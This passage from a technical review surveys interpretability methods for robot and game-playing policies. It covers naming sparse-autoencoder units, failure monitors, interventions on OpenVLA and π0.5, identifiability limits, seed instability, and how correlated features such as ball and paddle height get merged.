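| Arm moving | 900 | 60 | 1.00 | 0.07 | Qualifies, lower recall |
| Gripper near bowl | 300 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.16 | Rejected |

Recall prevents the vague "arm moving" from being chosen as the name. The result also depends on the threshold. Suppose the entry fires weakly in another 60 frames, and the gripper is about to close in only 23 of them. At the 0% threshold, the precision of "gripper closing next" is then 80/120, or 0.67, and the name fails. It therefore applies only to the entry's stronger activity.

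With thousands of entries and dozens of concepts, some will match by luck, so Ahmed and colleagues keep each name and threshold fixed and repeat the test on new recordings. The entry must pass the same limits and fire in at least five episodes, with no more than half of its firings coming from any one episode. They present this check partly as a reply to an earlier finding that most such entries are memorised. For OpenVLA, the new recordings included starting positions and a task that the method had never used. Some names held on these recordings, but the same procedure found none among the network's own neurons, random directions or the dictionary of an untrained copy.

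The advantage was smaller for the other policies. The table shows how many concepts had at least one name that held on new recordings. LingBot-VLA, a policy for a two-armed robot, had 74 possible concepts per task.

| Units | LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | π0.5, four LIBERO tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary entries | 37–39 | 16–23 | 42–53 |
| Single numbers in the activation | 22–29 | 12–14 | 13–16 |
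| Random directions | 14 | 12 | 8–11 |

In the bell task, random directions received names for 12 concepts, while one of the two dictionaries received names for only 16. A name that holds on new recordings therefore does not by itself show that the dictionary has isolated something special. The names also depend somewhat on the dictionary's random starting values. Two OpenVLA dictionaries shared 81 to 83% of their named entries, but only 73% of the shared entries had the same name in both.

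### Clamping and failure detection

The names of decision concepts imply how the robot should move, so Ahmed and colleagues tested them by clamping an entry (holding it fixed) at 1.5 times the highest value seen in training while the policy ran. For twelve of fourteen motion concepts in OpenVLA, clamping one entry raised the share of steps in the named direction from 0.00–0.25 to 0.92–1.00. Clamping other entries, or pushing the activation equally far in a random direction, never raised the share by more than 0.08. For the other two concepts, both for moving down, the share rose from about 0.35 to 0.68 and 0.54.

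This is strong evidence that OpenVLA's movements depend on these directions. But the researchers clamped only entries for motion, so matching is the only evidence for the names of state concepts such as "bowl grasped". When no name for a motion concept had held up on new recordings, they clamped the entry that matched the concept best, so some of the clamped entries had names that had not passed that check.

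In π0.5, clamping moved the arm the wrong way. Clamping the entry named for +x movement lowered the share of +x steps from 0.36 to 0.06, while clamping random entries gave 0.48. Entries labelled "−x" had the opposite effect, although they matched that concept too poorly to be named for it. Clamping one of them raised the share of +x steps to 1.00. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the name is still correct, because every direction that predicts the movement in π0.5 has this reversed effect, including probes trained with labels. The name describes when the entry is active, but anyone who used it to predict the effect of clamping would be wrong.

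MIND's failure monitor records whether each named entry is active, how often it has been active over three time spans, and how often it switches on and off. In its simplest form, the monitor combines these numbers, z, into a score

s = w · z + w₀

and raises an alarm when the score stays above a threshold for three frames. Because the score is a weighted sum, it splits exactly into a contribution from each concept. A language model turns the largest contributions into a short note. For example, if "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near bowl" is not, the note can report that the policy decided to close the gripper too early.

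The researchers measured detection with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. For π0.5, MIND's AUROC was 0.991, and that of a monitor using the full activations was 0.988. The uncertainty intervals overlap almost completely, so this is a tie. At the chosen thresholds, MIND caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful attempts, while the other monitor caught 95% and raised false alarms in 6%. The π0.5 result came from a tree-based version of MIND, whose score does not split into contributions as simply.

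Explaining the failures was much harder than detecting them. The notes gave the right type of failure for only 15 of 48 failed OpenVLA attempts, and a simple rule applied to the same record got 16 right. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the concepts, which don't cover all the stages that distinguish one type of failure from another. In a task where a physical robot had to place a lid on a pot, the notes were right for 3 of the 8 failures that could be scored.

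In the notes, an inactive entry also counts as evidence that the policy did not represent a concept. This is risky because an entry can qualify for the name "gripper closing next" while being inactive 95% of the times the gripper closes. On the physical robot, a linear probe detected every listed concept in the activations, including concepts that had no named entry.

### Units that match nothing on the list

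MIND's SAE is trained without the designer's list of concepts and can discover a unit that nobody expected. But the monitor uses only named entries, and the names come from that list. Suppose a policy finds the plate by a scratch on the table beside it, and a dictionary entry tracks the scratch. If "scratch" is not on the list, the entry may match no concept well enough and be dropped from the analysis, or it may fire almost only when the gripper is near the plate and be named "gripper near plate". In either case, a failure caused by moving the scratch will not be explained correctly.

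For π0.5, the monitor uses 4,425 named entries, about 12% of the entries in its six dictionaries. They share 31 concepts, an average of more than 140 entries per concept. Some entries that share a concept may respond to different things for which the list of concepts has no separate terms, as if it contained "animal" but neither "dog" nor "cat".

The tie in failure detection shows that the named entries carried enough information to recognise the failures in these tests. They may not have carried everything the policy used, since several correlated signals can reveal the same failure. Ahmed and colleagues could check for gaps by training a second monitor on the unnamed entries alone. If it detected failures that the named-entry monitor missed, the entries behind those alarms would be worth inspecting by hand.

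### Ways to change a unit while the agent runs

In the Pong example with three dictionary entries, the activation was (3, 4). The SAE with K = 1 described it as 5 times the direction (0.6, 0.8), which a person had named "enemy paddle still". A researcher could intervene in four ways:

| Intervention | What the researcher does | New activation |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Sets the entry to 0 | (0, 0) |
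| Clamping | Holds the entry at 7.5 | (4.5, 6) |
| Reconstruction | Replaces the activation with the SAE's version, here with the entry at 4.9 | (2.94, 3.92) |
| Override | Inserts the value from another situation, here frame B | (0, 2) |

Ablation and clamping change the activation from h to h + (v − f)u, where u is the entry's direction, f its current amount and v the new amount. Adding only this difference preserves any part of the activation that the SAE did not capture.

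An override can replace one value or a whole activation. Raman and colleagues note that a user can correct a wrong concept value in a concept bottleneck while the policy runs. Pravetz swapped cluster numbers in Go, and others have copied a robot's activations from one task into another.

Replacing the activation with its reconstruction tests whether the dictionary as a whole preserves the information the policy needs, but it does not test any particular unit.

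### Accurate reconstructions that stop a robot from working

Jin and colleagues trained SAEs on OpenVLA and π0.5. They then replaced the activations of one layer at a time with the SAE's reconstruction and compared each robot's success with its success in normal operation. Variance explained is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction preserves.

| Policy and layer | Variance explained | Normal success | Success with reconstruction |
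|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 91.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 99.8% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | 96.3–99.6% | 96.8% | 95.8–97.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, four layers | 95.9–99.7% | 96.4% | 95.8–97.2% |

At OpenVLA's middle layers, an SAE that explained more than 99% of the variance left the robot almost unable to complete a task. The π0.5 robot kept at least 95% success at every layer tested, even where the reconstruction was less accurate.

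Suppose an activation has two independent numbers, the first varying by about 100 and the second by about 1, and the robot's movement depends only on the second. A reconstruction that keeps the first and replaces the second with its average explains 99.99% of the variance but loses everything the movement depends on.

Jin and colleagues attribute the difference between the robots to the form of their outputs. OpenVLA writes each movement as seven tokens, each chosen from 256 possible values, so a small error can change which value it picks, and these errors build up from step to step. Failed runs typically ended with the arm almost still, so the camera image stopped changing and nothing prompted the policy to move again. π0.5 outputs continuous movements, which tolerate small errors better.

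That tolerance has limits. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained an SAE on π0.5's activations after averaging them over the 50 movements the model plans at once. The reconstruction explained more than 95% of the variance, but π0.5's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. The averaging had removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

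One remedy is to penalise reconstruction errors by their effect on the action. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) uses the gradient g, which measures how sensitive the log-probability of the robot's action is to each number in the activation. A small reconstruction error e changes that log-probability by about e · g, so training minimises the average of (e · g)² instead of ‖e‖². In the two-number example, g is zero for the larger number, so errors in that number are not penalised. On the robot policy MolmoAct2, this method reconstructed the activations less accurately but preserved the action probabilities better.

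MIND's OpenVLA dictionary may be missing something the policy needs. It reads layer 20, between two layers where Jin and colleagues' reconstructions made the robot fail, and it leaves 19.5% of the variance unexplained on one group of tasks. The unexplained variance doesn't disturb the robot, because the monitor only reads the activations, but no naming method can recover anything missing from the dictionary.

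### Ranking units by events in the robot's motion

A dictionary has far too many entries to test each one on a running robot, so Jin and colleagues chose candidates by looking for entries that change when something happens in the task. They found these moments from the path of the robot's hand, without using the activations. A program reduced the path to the fewest points that, when joined by straight lines, stayed close to the original. These points tend to fall where the motion changes, such as where the robot reaches for a bowl or lifts it, and a run contained about four to seven.

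The researchers then grouped similar points from runs of the same task, based on the camera images, the hand's position, the gripper and how much of the run had passed. They kept groups that appeared in at least half of the runs. This finds recurring events without a list of names, but only if they show up in the hand's path. If an object slips while the arm keeps moving as before, the method will miss it.

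They compared four ways of choosing entries:

1. Event-aligned entries briefly peak, switch on or switch off at an event. The score subtracts the entry's average activity in the surrounding steps, so constant activity counts for nothing.
2. Entries active near events have high average activity around those moments.
3. Entries active throughout have high average activity over the whole task.
4. Random entries come from the rest of those that are ever active.

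The researchers ablated the top five entries for OpenVLA and the top three for π0.5, one at a time. The table shows the robot's average success, with ranges across four layers for each part of π0.5.

| Ablated entries | OpenVLA, layer 31 | π0.5 backbone | π0.5 action expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 96.7–96.8% | 96.4% |
| Event-aligned | 48.8% | 94.2–96.0% | 0.0–15.2% |
| Active near events | 63.8% | 94.7–96.7% | 0.0–0.2% |
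| Active throughout | 63.5% | 94.0–96.7% | 0.0–0.2% |
| Random | 68.7% | 95.8–96.3% | 73.0–95.7% |

For OpenVLA, timing was a better guide than overall activity. In the π0.5 action expert, removing almost any highly active entry ruined the robot's performance, so the events gave no extra guidance.

Ablating single entries hardly affected the backbone, but when Jin and colleagues removed 16 random active entries together at its first layer, success on one group of tasks fell from 97.8% to 8.0%. Other entries can apparently make up for the loss of one but not of many, so a weak response to a single ablation doesn't mean that the entry is unused. Similarly, the CoinRun agent still avoided most buzzsaws after losing its buzzsaw factor.

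A large drop in success can also be misleading, because an edit may damage the policy generally. The researchers compared a milder edit of one SAE entry in the action expert with equally large changes in other directions. Success fell from 99.0% to 77.0% for the SAE entry, to 79.5% for a direction found by principal component analysis (a standard method for finding the largest variations in data), and to 89.0% for a random direction. Much of the drop could therefore be produced without an SAE. None of these milder edits had a clear effect in OpenVLA.

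### Why a successful intervention doesn't confirm the name

A name is a claim about which situations activate a unit. An intervention changes the unit while keeping the situation the same, and shows how the agent's action depends on the unit. If two names fit the recordings equally well, ablating or clamping the unit in those same situations cannot show which name is right.

In the Pong example, the ball may be high and approaching when the entry named "enemy paddle still" is active. Ablating the entry changes the activation from (3, 4) to (0, 0), the activation for a low ball moving away. If the agent follows the ball, it will probably move down instead of up. The researcher would correctly conclude that the entry matters, but might wrongly conclude that the agent watches for a motionless paddle.

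Jin and colleagues found signs of the same problem in robots. They took the top entry for each of 30 events in each policy and suppressed it both in the task where the event occurred and in a different task. If the entry were specific to its event, success should have fallen more in the event's task. In OpenVLA, success fell by 17.8 points in the event's task and 17.3 in the other task. In π0.5, it fell by 24.0 and 26.9. Many of these entries probably contribute to movements that the tasks share, such as reaching and grasping.

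Amplifying entries in the action expert produced similarly ambiguous results. One entry, picked at random, made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average, with all 30 attempts still succeeding, which might suggest the name "lift height". Another entry, chosen for its activity around events, increased the lift by 0.9 cm during the normal task but not when the robot received an unrelated instruction. Jin and colleagues conclude that their edits can change behaviour but don't establish that an entry produces the behaviour assigned to it.

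Changing a single entry also cannot separate two things that always occurred together in training. Grant and colleagues point out that a robot trained with a soup can always in the same place may learn a unit that stands for the can or for the place. Clamping that unit sends the arm to the same spot either way. They recorded activations during one task and inserted them while the robot was looking at a different scene. In 99.6% of episodes, π0.5 repeated the recorded task's path instead of adapting to the new scene. In a test with a physical arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 cm, and in all 50 runs the arm went to the old position, even if that meant grasping the wrong block or nothing.

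This suggests the inserted activations encode a place rather than an object. But in the simulated experiments, the researchers overwrote layers 16 and 17 of the action expert, close to its output. By those layers the network may already have turned "soup can" into a path for the arm, so the result doesn't rule out a unit for the object in an earlier layer.

An intervention is better evidence for a unit's name when the name predicts a specific change in new situations. In *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models*, researchers told a robot to put one object in a basket and changed two or three units at the word for that object to make it pick up a different one. They chose the units for this effect, then kept the same units while randomising the positions of the objects and the basket. The robot put the other object in the basket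 in 75.0% of 60 trials when the units were ordinary SAE entries, and in 93.3% when each unit spanned several directions. Because the positions varied, a remembered position could not explain this result.

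## How the method and the data decide what can be found

Researchers can only name and test the units that a discovery method returns, and those depend on choices they make before running it. Clustering, NMF and SAEs all solve versions of the same problem, as Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) point out in *Archetypal SAE*. Each takes a table H of recorded activations and looks for a table of codes A and a dictionary U that make ‖H − AU‖² small. The methods differ in their constraints:

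| Method | Constraint |
|---|---|
| k-means | Each code contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros |
| NMF | The codes and the dictionary contain no negative numbers |
| SAE | A small network computes each code, and few entries are above zero |

Without constraints, any dictionary with as many independent directions as the layer has neurons would rebuild every activation exactly. The researcher chooses a constraint, which determines which dictionary the method selects. Discovery therefore still depends on the designer's choices, but these are now assumptions about the shape of a concept instead of a list of concepts. Such assumptions are easier to overlook because they aren't stated in terms of specific objects such as balls or paddles.

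### Planes, angles and distances

In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out the assumptions built into three common types of SAE. An SAE's encoder first computes one score per dictionary entry, v = W_e h + b_e. It then projects v onto a set of permitted codes, which means replacing v with the nearest point in that set. A ReLU SAE permits any code without negative numbers, so it turns (2, −1) into (2, 0). A TopK SAE also allows at most K entries above zero.

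The method limits which activations can switch an entry on. In a ReLU SAE, entry j is active when wⱼ·h + bⱼ is above zero, so it is on for activations on one side of a plane and off for the rest. It can match a concept exactly only if some plane separates the activations that have the concept from those that don't. The same limit applies to JumpReLU, a variant in which each entry must exceed its own minimum value to be active.

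Suppose one number in a Pong agent's layer gives the ball's height relative to the agent's paddle, from −10 to 10. One ReLU unit can represent "ball above paddle" and another "ball below paddle", but no single cut-off isolates "ball level with paddle", which lies in the middle of the range, so no unit represents it. It can still be inferred, since the ball is level when neither unit is active, but a person who goes through the units one by one may never think of it.

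If the constants b_e are zero, doubling the activation doubles every score and the same K entries stay the largest, so TopK can separate concepts only by angle. It also uses K entries for every activation, which amounts to assuming that all concepts take up the same number of dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial data, with a cluster of points for each concept. In the first test, the points lay in a plane, and no straight line could separate a cluster near the centre from the others. The best ReLU and JumpReLU entries had an F1 score of 1 for an outer cluster but no more than 0.5 for an inner one. TopK did only moderately well on both. In the second test, five clusters filled 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions of a 128-dimensional space. TopK's reconstruction error for a cluster fell below 20% of the variance only when K exceeded the cluster's dimension,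 because K directions can span at most K dimensions. The other types adjusted the number of active entries, and their error stayed below 20% for nearly all clusters and settings.

The researchers then designed an SAE without these two limits, called SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder). Each entry has a prototype w, a point in the same space as the activations, and its score is −λ‖h − w‖², where λ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. The permitted codes are those whose values are non-negative and sum to 1. If λ is 1 and an activation's squared distances from three prototypes are 1, 1.4 and 4, the code is (0.7, 0.3, 0). If the squared distances are 0.1, 2 and 3, the code is (1, 0, 0). The number of active entries therefore varies, and an entry can respond to a limited region instead of everything beyond a plane.

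SpaDE's best entries had an F1 score of 1 for both the inner and the outer cluster. They also matched parts of speech perfectly in a small language model trained on an artificial grammar. In an image network, SpaDE had the best-matching entries for all ten classes of photograph, with perfect scores for a few, such as "French horn" and "gas pump".

These results show that the type of SAE matters, but they are weaker evidence for using SpaDE on game-playing agents. Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE for the two properties that they varied in their artificial data. They also studied only concepts that exclude each other, such as parts of speech, which suit a method based on distance to a prototype. Concepts in Pong can overlap, since the ball can be high and approaching at the same time. SpaDE can also divide a concept too finely, as it did with one of the clusters in the first test. The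 researchers do not claim that it is the best SAE for every purpose. They recommend fitting the design to how the concepts are arranged, but when a policy is unfamiliar, discovering that arrangement is part of the task.

Quantities that change gradually can also be hard to identify as single concepts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes concepts that lie along curved surfaces in the activations instead of single directions. An SAE can capture such a concept with a small group of directions that together span the surface, or it can tile the surface with entries that each cover one patch. If an SAE tiled the height of the ball, one entry might respond when the ball is in the lowest tenth of the screen and another when it is in the next tenth. Someone naming these entries separately would get ten narrow concepts and could miss that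 they form a single scale.

### What the recordings alone cannot settle

Every method needs such assumptions. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved this for a closely related problem, unsupervised disentanglement, in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Disentanglement means recovering the separate factors behind a set of data, such as the position and colour of an object in a picture, with one unit per factor. Unsupervised methods do this without labels.

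A simple case shows why this fails. Let x and y be two independent factors that follow the same bell curve. Now define

s = (x + y)/√2 and d = (x − y)/√2

The variables s and d are also independent and follow the same bell curve as x and y. Data produced from x and y could equally well have come from s and d, so the data can't show which pair is real. The theorem extends this to any two or more independent factors with a probability density. They can be recombined in infinitely many ways so that every new factor depends on every old one while the data look exactly the same. A method that recovers one set of factors is wrong if another set was the true one.

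NMF allows no negative numbers. This is the kind of assumption the theorem requires, and it resolved a similar ambiguity in the four Pong frames. Locatello and colleagues stress that disentanglement may still be possible in practice, because real data can have structure that a suitable assumption exploits.

Sparsity is another such assumption, and under some conditions it is enough to make an activation's code unique. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a condition based on the spark of a dictionary, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2m, an activation has at most one code with m or fewer active entries. The earlier SAE example had the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). No two of them are parallel, but any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark is 3. Codes with one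 active entry are therefore unique, since 3 is greater than 2. Codes with up to two active entries are not guaranteed to be unique, since 3 is less than 4, and the activation (3, 4) has two of them, (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5).

This condition concerns codes for a known dictionary, but an SAE also has to learn the dictionary. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers know little about whether SAEs learn dictionaries that meet such conditions.

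Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six disentanglement methods on seven sets of images with known factors. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. The method and the strength of its main setting together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. They found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels, which matters for discovery because nobody has labels for the concepts yet.

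The theorem applies to methods that learn only from data, but someone explaining a policy can also intervene on the policy itself. Suppose the agent's action depends on x and not on y. Changing x then changes the action and changing y does not, whereas changing either s or d changes it. An intervention can therefore give a reason to choose one description when the recordings fit both equally well. The attributions in the CoinRun study and the extra loss term in the Game of Hidden Rules both add some of this information about what affects the action while the method is still looking for units.

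### Units that change with the random seed

Repeated runs would return the same units if the constraints and the recordings fully determined them. PRISM's clusters differed between runs, and so do the units of many SAEs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the entries of the two dictionaries one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each (an angle of at most about 46 degrees).

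For the language model Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 entries per dictionary, only 30% of the entries were shared. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, with 32,000 entries per dictionary, 42% were shared. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the entries in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK ones.

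Entries that didn't recur in the second dictionary were often readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. An automatic test rated this description of the entry highly, but the closest entry in the second dictionary had an unrelated meaning. A researcher with only the second dictionary would have had no sign that anything was missing. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but doesn't give a complete list of the features a model uses.

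More recent results are less bleak. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the language model GPT-2. About 52% of the entries had a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% had a match in 5% or fewer. With up to ten times the usual training, the unstable share levelled off at around 8%. Removing unstable entries hardly affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of stable ones, so both evidently depend mostly on the stable entries. Dictionaries trained on a GPT-2 with random weights still received plausible descriptions but had few stable entries, so checking stability can help expose a failure that descriptions hide.

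The unstable entries rarely recurred individually, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations from 100 directions in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the directions lying in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but entries for the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. The method found the plane but described it with different directions each time. This resembles the choice between the pair x and y and the pair s and d, and it suggests that researchers should sometimes treat a group of entries as one unit.

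Stability also depends on settings that researchers usually choose for other reasons. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three TopK SAEs on the language model Pythia-70m at each of three values of K. At K = 64, 64% of entries had a match in both of the other runs, compared with 56% at K = 128 and 3% at K = 256. Most entries at K = 256 were almost never active, but even among the rest, only about 16% were stable.

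Lim and colleagues could also predict from a single run which entries would recur in other runs. Their classifier used six simple measurements and had an AUROC of 0.869. The most useful measurement was how close an entry's direction was to its ten nearest neighbours. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, entries in crowded regions were more stable than isolated ones. Such predictions save the most compute for large language models. The layers of many game-playing agents have only a few hundred neurons, so training several dictionaries and comparing them should take little compute.

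### Archetypal SAEs

Fel and colleagues tried to prevent the instability by restricting the dictionary. In an archetypal SAE, every direction has to be a weighted average of real activations, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. Using all the activations would be too slow, so the researchers first reduced them to 32,000 k-means centres, C, and then trained only the weights W. A relaxed version adds a small correction Λ:

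U = WC + Λ, with the size of Λ limited

The next table compares dictionaries of 2,000 directions for the image network DINOv2. Stability is the average cosine similarity between two dictionaries after the best one-to-one matching, where 1 means identical. The two NMF variants also work on activations with negative values.

| Method | Stability | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 89.5% |
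| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.927 | 89.3% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 67.4% |
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 55.5% |

The archetypal SAE was about as stable as NMF and reconstructed the activations about as well as TopK. But part of its stability may come from initialisation. In the published pseudocode, each direction starts at one of the k-means centres, so runs that use the same centres would start from the same dictionary.

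Fel and colleagues also tested whether the methods could recover known concepts. They made collages of four objects drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and gave each dictionary one direction per object in the set. For each object, they measured how often the best single unit correctly showed whether the object was present. On DINOv2, the best unit was right 77% of the time with k-means, 81% with TopK, 83% with semi-NMF and 95% with the strict archetypal SAE. Most objects are missing from any one collage, so a unit that was never active would be right 56% of the time with 9 objects and 80% with 20, which makes the lower figures less impressive.

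The restriction adds another assumption about the form of a concept, that its direction lies among the recorded activations. This makes the dictionary depend more on which activations the researcher recorded. Stability is also weak evidence that the units are correct, because a method that makes the same mistake in every run, such as merging the ball and the enemy's paddle, is still stable.

### Two heights that move together

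Pong shows how the recordings can produce such an error. Let b be the height of the ball and e the height of the enemy's paddle, both scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Assume that their correlation ρ is 0.98, a little below the 99.6% that Delfosse and colleagues measured. The two heights can also be written as a shared height and a gap:

u = (b + e)/√2, with variance 1 + ρ = 1.98

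v = (b − e)/√2, with variance 1 − ρ = 0.02

The total variance is 2, so u accounts for 99% of it (99.8% at the measured correlation). A method that can use only one direction for these two quantities will return something very close to u, because that minimizes reconstruction error. It therefore represents the intended cue and the shortcut as a single unit.

Naming the unit doesn't separate the two heights it merges. The correlation of u with each height is √((1 + ρ)/2), or about 0.995, so the names "ball height" and "enemy's paddle height" fit the unit equally well.

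A larger dictionary may not stop an SAE from mixing correlated features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained SAEs on artificial activations made from two known features. When the SAE had only one entry and the features were correlated, the entry often mixed them, because rebuilding both roughly gave a lower error than rebuilding one exactly. With two entries, the SAE separated the correlated features, but their correlation was only about 0.13, with one feature active 20% of the time when the other was present and 10% when it was absent. In two language models, the researchers found some mixing in every SAE they tested, including those with 65,536 entries.

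*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that if two features always occur together in the recordings, no method that only tries to rebuild the activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) likewise lists low co-occurrence as one of the conditions under which an SAE provably recovers individual features.

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) studied 4,260 models in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*. They used sets of simple images and correlated two factors, such as an object's size and the angle from which it was seen. When the correlation was strong, one unit typically followed the two factors as they rose and fell together, and another followed the small differences between them. These correspond to u and v. A score for how hard two factors are to tell apart was 0.38 for size and angle at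 the strongest correlation and 0.08 when they were independent.

These models assume that their units vary independently. Träuble and colleagues proved that, under this assumption, a model can match correlated data perfectly only if it mixes the factors. Better training therefore does not remove the problem and can even favour the mixture. The proof does not apply to SAEs and NMF, which make different assumptions, but training them to reduce reconstruction error also does little to keep b and e apart.

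### Recordings in which the heights come apart

In the game with a lazy enemy, the paddle stays where it returned the ball while the ball moves on. Suppose a layer has one neuron for each height, measured from the bottom of the screen, and a researcher tries to describe four frames with the single direction (1, 1):

| Frame | Ball, enemy | Best reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game, both low | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |
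| Ordinary game, both high | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | 0 |
| Lazy enemy low, ball high | (3, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) | 4.5 |
| Lazy enemy high, ball low | (0, 3) | (1.5, 1.5) | 4.5 |

The merged unit fits ordinary play perfectly but fails on the new frames. NMF with two factors now has only one exact solution, apart from scale and order: (1, 0) for the ball and (0, 1) for the enemy. Because NMF allows no negative numbers, a frame in which the enemy's height is 0 can only come from a factor that leaves the enemy out, and the same applies to the ball.

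The new frames also help if the layer contains only one of the heights, even though there is then nothing to separate. If that height is the enemy paddle's, the unit's activity in these frames would follow the paddle instead of the ball, so the name "ball height" would no longer fit.

A few such frames are not enough. Suppose the heights are independent in a share p of the recordings and have a correlation of 0.98 in the rest, with the same averages and variances throughout. If p is 1%, the gap v accounts for 1.5% of the variance instead of 1%, and a method still loses little by ignoring it. If p is 50%, v accounts for 25.5%. The result also depends on the method. Principal component analysis, which allows negative numbers, would return u and v even when p is 50%.

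Researchers need a suspicion before they can choose these recordings. Delfosse and colleagues got theirs from their decision tree, and would not have got it from recordings of ordinary play. Träuble and colleagues found that 100 labelled images reduced the score for size and angle from 0.38 to 0.17, but someone likewise has to know which two factors to label.

Their other, less demanding remedy was to train models on pairs of images that differed in only one factor, without specifying which one. This often separated the factors completely, even though the pairs preserved the correlation and so differences in a correlated factor were usually very small. The researchers suggest that neighbouring video frames might provide such pairs. In Pong, the enemy paddle follows the ball with a small delay, so ordinary recordings may contain moments when the ball has moved and the paddle has not. Whether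 these moments would be enough to separate the two heights in a Pong agent's activations is untested.

A researcher could also vary the game without suspecting anything in particular, for example by using several opponents or by changing each number in the game's memory in turn. Neuwirth and Riley came across the Pong shortcut because they had changed the opponent for an unrelated reason. But as the changes become more unusual, more of the recorded frames will be unlike any the agent saw in training, and its activations on those frames may not reflect how it normally plays.

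### Five approaches at the four points of choice

The last table rates how much the designer's expectations can shape each approach's results through the data, the form of the units, their names and the tests. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence so far. A loop that only selects from a fixed bank of concepts belongs in the first row, since it cannot add to the bank. No approach gets a "low" for testing, because a researcher always has to decide what to change and which outcome to measure.

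| Approach | Data | Form | Naming | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vocabulary | Medium: a bottleneck shows which of two correlated concepts it uses, but an explanation fitted to an existing network can swap them | High: every unit is a listed concept or a listed function of such concepts | Low: each concept has a definition from the start | High: researchers can change only what is on the list |
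| Clustering | High: quantities that move together in the recordings end up in the same clusters | High: each moment gets one label, and the distance measure and K shape the groups | High: people look for something familiar that the frames share | High: swapping labels tests a new policy, not the original one |
| NMF | High: one factor can cover two correlated quantities | Medium: several factors can be active, but their number is preset and they can only add up | Medium: people can study each of a few dozen factors, though many stay unnamed | Medium: researchers can remove a factor from the agent itself, but they choose which failures to count |
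| SAE | High: a wide dictionary helps mainly when correlations are weak | Medium: thousands of units are possible, but each type of SAE favours certain shapes | High: there are too many entries to inspect, so names often come from a fixed list, as in MIND, or from a language model | Medium: researchers can change entries while the agent runs, but only a small share of them |
| Proposal loop | Medium: people know that the ball and the paddle are different things, but only unexplained cases prompt new concepts | Low: a concept can be anything that people can put into words and check | High: a person or a language model has to think of the concept first | High: most tests compare concepts with recorded moves, which correlated concepts match equally well |

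## Spurious and unreadable concepts

A spurious concept is a discovered unit, or a name for one, that looks meaningful for reasons unrelated to how the policy chooses its actions. The unit may fit only a handful of recordings or be an artifact of the discovery method, or its name may match it by luck. Other units affect the policy but are unreadable, meaning that nobody can describe them in words.

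### Units tied to a few demonstrations

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on robot policies and classified most of the dictionary entries as memorised, meaning tied to particular episodes (single attempts at a task) or scenes. They studied OpenVLA and two versions of π0.5. One version was trained further on the simulated LIBERO tasks, and the other on DROID, a large collection of recordings from real robots in many places. For each frame, they averaged the activations of all image patches and instruction words into one vector, and they trained the SAEs on these averages.

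They relied mainly on two measurements. Episode coverage c is the share of episodes in which an entry is active at least once. Onset count o is the average number of times the entry switches on per episode, counting only episodes in which it is active. For example, one LIBERO entry switched on at each grasp and each placement, so it had two onsets in tasks with one object and four in tasks with two. It was active in over 99% of episodes. A memorised entry is typically active in very few episodes, and in those it switches on once and stays on.

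Swann and colleagues labelled 15 entries as general and 15 as memorised by hand, then fitted a classifier to these labels. It also uses the entry's average peak activity a and its relative run length r, the average length of an active stretch as a share of the episode. For LIBERO, the classifier is

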